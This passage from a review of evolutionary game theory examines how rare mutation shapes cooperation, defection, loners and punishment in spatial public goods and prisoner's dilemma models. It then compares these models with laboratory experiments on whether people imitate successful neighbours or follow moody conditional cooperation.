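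A grid of this size has about 2.6 mutations per step at that rate. If mutants are equally likely to take any of the four strategies, an ordinary defector appears among the cooperators about once every four steps at the start. It spreads there because cooperators can't survive next to defectors at r = 3.5. When the growing patch of defectors reaches an area of punishers, the punishers replace them. Punishers therefore take over the cooperators' cells much faster than they would have if the border between the two had moved by itself.

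The number of defectors rose, then fell just before the punishers prevailed, because few cooperators were left to exploit. Helbing and colleagues compare mutation to a catalyst, which speeds up a process without changing its result. For this starting mixture, however, mutation probably also changes the result of some runs, because random drift alone would give cooperators a 40% chance of eventually taking over.

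### Cooperation that depends on the absence of defectors

In Takesue's 2025 study, a safe option replaces staying out, and mutation can reverse the outcome. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and a cooperator who meets anyone else earns S. A defector earns T from a cooperator and nothing from other players. A player who chooses the safe option always earns σ, but their partner does not automatically earn σ too, as a loner's partner does.

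With S = −0.16, T = 1.6 and σ = 0.38, every run without mutation ended with only cooperators. Players using the safe option replaced the defectors early on, which left compact clusters of cooperators free to expand. When Takesue added a mutation rate of 0.0001, new defectors entered the clusters and stopped them from growing, and players using the safe option took over.

A single defector inside a cluster of cooperators earns 6.4, while the cooperators next to it earn 2.84 and soon copy it. As defection spreads, the defectors behind the front have no cooperating neighbours and earn nothing, so they copy loners, who take the safe option and earn 1.52.

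Cooperators then find it hard to return. Two adjacent cooperators among players using the safe option earn 0.52 each. The smallest group in which every cooperator earns more than 1.52 is a 2 × 2 block, where each earns 1.68. In the voluntary prisoner's dilemma, two adjacent cooperators are enough, because each also receives σ from the loners around it.

Even a mutation rate of one in 100 million was often enough to end full cooperation. Mutations still occur at this rate because simulations are long and grids are large. The smallest grid, with 120 cells a side, would have about 29 mutations during the 200,000 steps that Takesue typically allowed for the population to settle. About a third of these would introduce defectors, and a single defector in the right place may be enough to end full cooperation.

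Mutation did not prevent coexistence in a cycle. When a safe option replaced the loners, cooperators, defectors and players who chose it coexisted at a mutation rate of 0.0001 over a range of payoffs. Defectors are always present in such a cycle, so the few that mutation adds make little difference. Takesue concludes that cyclic dominance was the most robust way for cooperation to survive in this game.

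An outcome is therefore robust to rare mutation if the strategies that mutation brings back cannot spread in it, or are already part of it. Punishers can stop returning defectors from spreading if the fine is high enough. Cooperators who prevailed only because the last defector died out cannot stop them, and a lower mutation rate mainly delays the collapse of cooperation.

### A test of starting patterns

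Lee and colleagues added rare mutation to their model with uniform and selective punishers to check the fines needed to overcome defectors. They used a grid of 1,200 by 1,200 cells with r = 2.5 and a cost of 0.4, running each setting 30 times for 100,000 steps. A mutation rate of one in a million left these fines at about 0.46 and 0.54 and did not noticeably change the strategies' shares.

Without mutation, the threshold was 0.54 when the grid began as a random mixture of strategies and 0.51 when it began as blocks of single strategies. Lee and colleagues conclude that rare mutation removes this dependence on the starting pattern, because it keeps moving the population out of states in which it would otherwise be stuck. But they added mutation only to runs that began from a random mixture, where the threshold stayed at 0.54. To show that mutation removes the effect of the blocks, they would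 also have to add it to runs that start from blocks.

Mutation did not eliminate the remaining cooperators, although it did in Helbing and colleagues' test at the same rate. The cooperators probably survived here because they were few and surrounded by punishers instead of occupying large areas of their own. At a fine of 0.5, a defector that replaces a lone cooperator among uniform punishers receives 10 from the five pools and loses all 10 in fines.

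### Mutation as a remedy for small grids

Large grids keep strategies from dying out by chance, so Helbing and colleagues used grids of up to 1,200 cells a side in their mutation-free model. *Mutation mitigates finite-size effects in spatial evolutionary games* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether mutation could do the same with far fewer players.

They returned to the public goods game with cooperators, defectors and loners, in which Szabó and Hauert had found that all three strategies coexist between r = 2 and r = 4.6005. Close to these limits, one strategy is rare and easily lost. On a 200 by 200 grid without mutation, the defectors died out at r = 2.02 and cooperators then took over. At r = 4.6, the loners sometimes died out. With a mutation rate of one in a million, the shares of all three strategies matched those on a 2,000 by 2,000 grid. Away from the limits, mutation at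 this rate had no effect.

The rate has to be high enough to replace a lost strategy promptly but low enough not to affect the competition itself. Shen and colleagues found that these rates worked:

| | 50 by 50 cells | 200 by 200 cells |
|---|---|---|
| r = 2.02 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 |
| r = 4.6 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 |

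A lower mutation rate is enough on a larger grid, partly because more players can mutate. The larger grid also needs fewer mutations in total, because strategies die out less often there. At the lowest rate that worked on each grid for r = 2.02, there was one mutation every 40 steps on the small grid and one every 250 steps on the larger one.

Shen and colleagues' results for the small grid at r = 4.6 are not entirely consistent. A mutation rate of one in a million was too low when they varied the rate, but a grid of 50 by 50 cells was large enough at that same rate when they varied the grid size.

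Increasing the grid size without mutation can be misleading. At r = 2.02, grids from 50 to 800 cells a side all gave the same result, but a grid of 2,000 cells a side showed that it was wrong. A researcher who checked only whether the result held across the smaller sizes would have accepted it. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend varying the mutation rate as well.

Mutation does not always make a smaller grid reproduce the results of a much larger one. One simulated game had eight strategies, and players using five of them contributed only if the number of defectors in their group was low enough. On a grid of 200 by 200 cells, a mutation rate of one in a million left a gap between the results and those of a much larger grid. On a grid of 50 by 50 cells, no mutation rate reproduced the large-grid results.

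### When more mutation increases cooperation

Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* that mutation raised cooperation above its level with little or no mutation. Players first decided whether to send a costless signal, then played a prisoner's dilemma in which they could respond to the other player's signal, which gave eight possible strategies. The 2,500 players each had four neighbours on a grid and copied them under strong selection.

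Without mutation, most runs ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. Averaged over many payoffs, cooperation was highest at a mutation rate of about 0.001. At higher rates, cooperation fell, then rose towards one half as behaviour became random.

The strategies replaced one another in a cycle. Players who signalled and cooperated only with others who signalled replaced defectors. Unconditional cooperators, who lose no payoff by responding to signals, then replaced those players. Silent players who defected against anyone who signalled exploited these cooperators, and defectors returned. At a mutation rate of 0.00001, a population of defectors did not change. At 0.0001, cooperation rose and fell in large, slow waves with long periods of defection between them. At 0.01 and above, mutation broke up cooperative clusters before they could grow.

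A low mutation rate leaves defectors in place for so long because a single conditional cooperator rarely spreads. In the example that Song and colleagues examined, responding to signals lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 per neighbour, so one surrounded by defectors earns −0.4 while the defectors earn nothing. It has only about a 2% chance of being copied by a neighbour before it becomes a defector. With 2,500 players and a mutation rate of 0.00001, a pair of conditional cooperators should appear only about once every 18,000 steps, and each run lasts 30,000 steps. At a rate of 0.001, a pair should appear about once every 180 steps.

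These waiting times depend on the number of players, so the best mutation rate may be lower on a larger grid. Mutation also helps only if the payoffs let conditional cooperators survive. When the temptation to defect or the cost of responding to signals was high, mutation did not produce a peak in cooperation. On scale-free networks, where cooperation was already nearly complete, mutation only reduced it.

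### Models with all four strategies

No study of imitation on a grid appears to have varied the mutation rate with cooperators, defectors, loners and punishers all present. Helbing and colleagues left out loners. Shen, He and colleagues left out punishers, as did Takesue.

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) come closest to this topic in *Exit options sustain altruistic punishment and decrease the second-order free-riders*, which combines cooperation, defection and punishment with an exit option on networks. They conclude that the exit option can sustain punishers and reduce second-order free riding, but does not always help. Takesue cites this study and still lists the combination of punishment, spatial structure and mutation as future work.

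Other recent work on the four strategies still uses well-mixed populations. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) presents a model in which players who stay out can add to the public good or damage it. Punishers survive over a narrower range of r when these players damage the public good than when they have no effect on it.

Existing results suggest that if punishers contribute and the fine is high, they should dominate under rare mutation much as they do without loners. A mutant loner among punishers earns less than its neighbours if σ is below r − 1, so it would soon copy them. A mutant defector would also struggle to spread. But loners would replace punishers who do not contribute, such as Kim and Lee's.

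### The contrast with best response

Loners can return to a grid of defectors without mutation if players use best response, but not if they imitate their neighbours. Cooperators cannot return to a grid of loners without mutation under either rule. If mutation produces two cooperators side by side on a grid of loners, they can start to spread under imitation, but not on Kim and Lee's grid.

The same mutation rate can therefore have opposite effects. In Shen, He and colleagues' model, where players revise about once per step, a rate of 0.001 was still low enough to preserve cooperators, defectors and loners on a 50 by 50 grid at r = 2.02. In Kim and Lee's model, the same rate left almost only loners. The two models also use different games and neighbourhoods, so the revision rule may not explain the whole contrast.

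## Experiments on copying and random switching

The revision rule and the mutation rate largely determine which strategies survive in the models. Experiments with paid volunteers have produced estimates of both. People switch strategies at random far more often than most models assume, and researchers disagree about how much people copy successful neighbours.

### Volunteers and the loner cycle

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, tested whether the option to stay out produces the predicted cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners. Semmann's doctoral thesis, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), describes the design in detail. In the experiment, 280 biology students played in 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer drew six members of a group, who could either receive €1.25 for staying out or take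 part. Participants then chose whether to contribute €1.25 to a pool, without knowing how many others had joined. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 3.6 and divided it equally among the participants. Each euro contributed returned 60 cents to its contributor if all six took part, and €1.20 if only three did.

During the first seven rounds, the screen showed invented choices that made some groups seem to consist mostly of defectors, and others mostly of cooperators or mostly of loners. In round eight, the students' real choices followed the predicted order. They were most likely to stay out when their group had seemed to be mostly defectors, to contribute when it had seemed to be mostly loners, and to defect when it had seemed to be mostly cooperators.

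In the remaining 50 rounds, the students saw one another's real choices. When the most common strategy changed from one round to the next, it moved in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite direction. The groups did not change in sync, so the average shares hardly changed. In the last 15 rounds, they were 32% loners, 29% cooperators and 39% defectors. Theory predicted at least 42% loners. It also predicted that 38% of the non-loners would cooperate, slightly below the actual 43%.

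We cannot tell from the cycle whether the students copied successful players or worked out the best reply. If the screen shows four defectors, one cooperator and one loner, the defectors earn €0.90 each, the cooperator loses €0.35 and the loner earns €1.25. Staying out is then both the most successful choice shown and the best reply to the others' choices.

### Measuring copying on a small grid

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) measured copying directly. They divided 400 students into 25 groups of 16 and placed each group on a 4 by 4 torus, where everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds, and in ten groups the computer reshuffled them every round. For each neighbour, a player earned €0.30 from mutual cooperation, €0.40 from defecting against a cooperator, €0.10 from mutual defection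 and nothing from cooperating with a defector. After each round, players saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs.

*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) reports on treatments with and without fixed neighbours. Cooperation began at about 70% in both treatments and then declined. Fixed neighbours made no significant difference, and stable clusters of cooperators did not form. People also changed their choices in the same way in both treatments.

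At first, 62% of choices agreed with Nowak and May's rule of copying the highest scorer. The share that disagreed started at 38% and shrank by about 4% of its value per round. With only two options, a random choice agrees with the rule half the time, so Traulsen and colleagues assumed that as many random choices had agreed with the rule as had disagreed. On that assumption, 76% of choices were random at the start. Their formula gives about 30% by round 25.

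Players whose four neighbours had all made the same choice as they had provide a second estimate. They had nobody different to copy, so any switch was spontaneous:

| Player and all four neighbours | Switching under imitation | Switching under best response | Observed switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| Defected | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The first figure is based on only 45 cases and the second on 1,400. The two estimates agree well. According to the formula, about half of all choices during the experiment were random, and half of those would have changed the player's action.

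### Comparison with the models

The exploration rate is therefore about 0.5 if a random choice can repeat the player's last action, and about 0.25 if it must differ. Both figures are far above the rates at which most of the grid models change their behaviour:

| Model | Mutation rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee, everyone revising at once | 0.001 | Almost only loners remain |
| Song and colleagues, grid with signals | 0.001 | Cooperation is highest |
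| Ichinose and colleagues, two strategies on a grid | 0.01 | Imitation reduces cooperation whatever its share |
| Helbing and colleagues, punishers on a grid | About 0.01 | Defectors take over most of the grid |
| Traulsen and colleagues, well-mixed with punishers | About 0.2 | Mostly cooperators or mostly defectors |
| Traulsen and colleagues, well-mixed with punishers | 0.5 | Cooperators lead |

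People thus switch strategies at random at rates where clusters disappear in the grid models and where the well-mixed model predicts that cooperators will be the most common type. That prediction depends on punishers, which the students' game did not include.

In the experiment, everyone revised every round, so p = 1, and the ratio of mutation to revision was about 0.25. All four of Kim and Lee's strategies survived at ratios of 0.1 and 1, on either side of this value. At p = 1, loners were the most common at the lower ratio and cooperators at the higher one. If people explored as much with four options as with two, all four strategies would probably survive on the Moore grid, helped by continual random switching.

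Exploration might eventually become rare, but if it kept falling by 4% a round, it would take about 110 rounds to drop from 76% to 1%, more than four times the length of the experiment. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on these results, suggests that exploration prevents neighbourhoods from supporting cooperation over the periods that experiments can cover. This leaves open what would happen over much longer periods.

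### Larger grids

A grid of 16 players has little room for clusters, so *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) placed 169 volunteers on a 13 by 13 torus with Moore neighbourhoods, as in Nowak and May's model. With each neighbour, a player earned 7 cents if both cooperated, 10 cents for defecting against a cooperator and nothing if the neighbour defected. The experimenters called the two actions blue and yellow in the instructions to avoid suggesting which was friendlier.

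With fixed neighbours, cooperation started above 50% and settled near 20% after about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% in the second part, when the computer reshuffled the neighbours every round. In the third part, with fixed neighbours again, it started at 32% and soon fell to about the same level. Simulated players who copied the highest scorer on the same grid ended with either no cooperation or almost full cooperation.

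More than 70% of the volunteers' choices matched that of the most successful player in their neighbourhood. But the match was just as good when the researchers shuffled the players' positions in the data, so that volunteers were compared with random players instead of their real neighbours. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody reported copying the best neighbour.

Most players instead reacted to what their neighbours had done. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated. In the third part, they cooperated again more than half the time when at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected seldom cooperated, and did so slightly less often when more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. In the first part, 125 players followed it, 41 always or mostly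 defected, and three always or mostly cooperated. The researchers argue that some of what looks like random mutation is deliberate, because players may cooperate to encourage others or defect to exploit them.

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the test with 1,229 people. They placed 625 on a 25 by 25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where players had between two and 16 neighbours. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both, although in many simulations unequal networks like the second strongly favour it. The payoffs that players saw in their neighbourhood did not predict their next choice.

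### Neighbours' actions and neighbours' payoffs

*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed all three grid experiments. It found no significant evidence that people copied the highest scorer, but all three data sets were compatible with moody conditional cooperation.

Players on the 4 by 4 grids switched actions more often when a neighbour with the other action was further ahead in payoff, which had seemed to support the noisy copying rule. But a player's payoff depends on how many neighbours cooperate, and among players with the same number of cooperating neighbours, the difference in payoff did not affect switching. Simulated moody cooperators also appeared to respond to payoffs, but simulated noisy copiers did not show the moody pattern.

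Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, found opposing evidence by varying what players knew. They placed 144 people on 4 by 4 grids for 50 rounds; 80 saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs, and 64 saw only the choices. Overall cooperation was similar in the two groups, but the players who saw payoffs responded more strongly to them. In the regression, each extra point of payoff difference raised the odds of switching by about 7% when payoffs were visible and about 3% when they were hidden.

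This is more direct evidence than the reanalysis, because hiding the payoffs removes the information that an imitator needs. It does not prove imitation, because seeing a neighbour earn more may instead provoke an emotional reaction, as Grujić and Lenaerts point out. Their players also showed the moody pattern: having cooperated in the previous round raised the chance of cooperating by 35 percentage points, and each cooperating neighbour raised it by about 3. Payoffs thus seem to influence people, but less than the models assume.

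The low level of cooperation may also be due to the payoffs that the experimenters chose. Grujić and Lenaerts discuss a proposal by David Rand and colleagues that a fixed network supports cooperation only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the number of neighbours. Their formula for this ratio gives the following comparison:

| Experiment | Neighbours | Benefit-to-cost ratio | Cooperation later in the game |
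|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues, 2010 | 4 | 3 | About 15% |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 8 | 5.7 | About 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 4 | 5.7 | About 30% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | 5 | 30–40% |

The two games that met the condition ended with more cooperation, but still less than the 45–60% that Grujić and Lenaerts had expected. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) concludes from the larger experiments that such a threshold essentially works. The grid experiments therefore do not rule out that fixed neighbours help when cooperation is more profitable.

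### Imitation and best response as assumptions

Strict imitation cannot explain these results, because people often chose an action that none of their neighbours had used. Adding frequent mutation to imitation allows such choices, but it also breaks up the clusters that protect cooperators in the models. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) replaced imitation with the behaviour observed in experiments, and found that population structure then neither helped nor harmed cooperation.

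The best-response rule allows players to choose new actions, but it predicts the wrong ones. On the 13 by 13 grid, a player earned 3 cents more by defecting for each neighbour who cooperated, or 24 cents more if all eight did. Under this rule, players would have the strongest reason to defect when many neighbours cooperated, but players who had just cooperated were most likely to cooperate again in those neighbourhoods.

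They may have been thinking about later rounds, which Kim and Lee's players ignore. When the computer reshuffled the neighbours every round, the conditional cooperators reversed their behaviour and cooperated less when more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation is a form of direct reciprocity, which makes sense only if the same people meet again.

*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) offers a third possibility, reinforcement learning, in which people repeat actions that have worked well for them. Of the rules it compared, only the one based on reinforcement learning made moody conditional cooperation evolutionarily stable.

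It is uncertain how far this applies to four strategies. With two actions and eight neighbours, a moody player has to distinguish 18 situations, because it has two possible previous actions and can have from zero to eight cooperating neighbours. With four strategies, it has to distinguish 660. The 2014 comparative analysis acknowledges that the rule quickly becomes complex as options are added, and that rules similar to noisy copying might then describe people better. In Semmann and colleagues' three-option game, the most common choice did tend to change in the direction that payoffs favoured.

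### Untested parts of the four-strategy model

Semmann and colleagues let participants stay out, but their experiment had no grid or fines. In the grid experiments, everyone had to take part and nobody could punish. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons* (2012) compared individual fines with a common punishment pool, but in public goods groups rather than on a grid. Li and colleagues reported in 2018 that punishment reduced the benefits of network structure in social dilemma experiments.

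None of these experiments combined a grid, the option to stay out and punishment, so they do not test Kim and Lee's central prediction that people cooperate when they have both defectors and punishers nearby. An experiment could test this by giving volunteers the same choice as a cooperator in the stable band, who has two cooperators, three defectors and three punishers as neighbours. Volunteers would need the option to punish without contributing.

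*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* proposes letting people temporarily refuse to play with particular neighbours. This would help separate those who defect because they fear being exploited from those who want to exploit others. Kim and Lee's loners instead withdraw from all eight neighbours at once.

These experiments also did not test the effect of the revision probability, p, because every player chose anew each round. An experimenter could lower p by letting only a random tenth of the players choose each round while the others kept their previous action.

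Mutation is harder to control. A computer could replace some choices at random, much as it did on the 13 by 13 grid for the few players who ran out of time, but it can't reduce the exploring people do on their own. Kim and Lee's cooperators almost disappear at a mutation rate of 0.001, and the students on the 4 by 4 grids switched spontaneously about 250 times as often.
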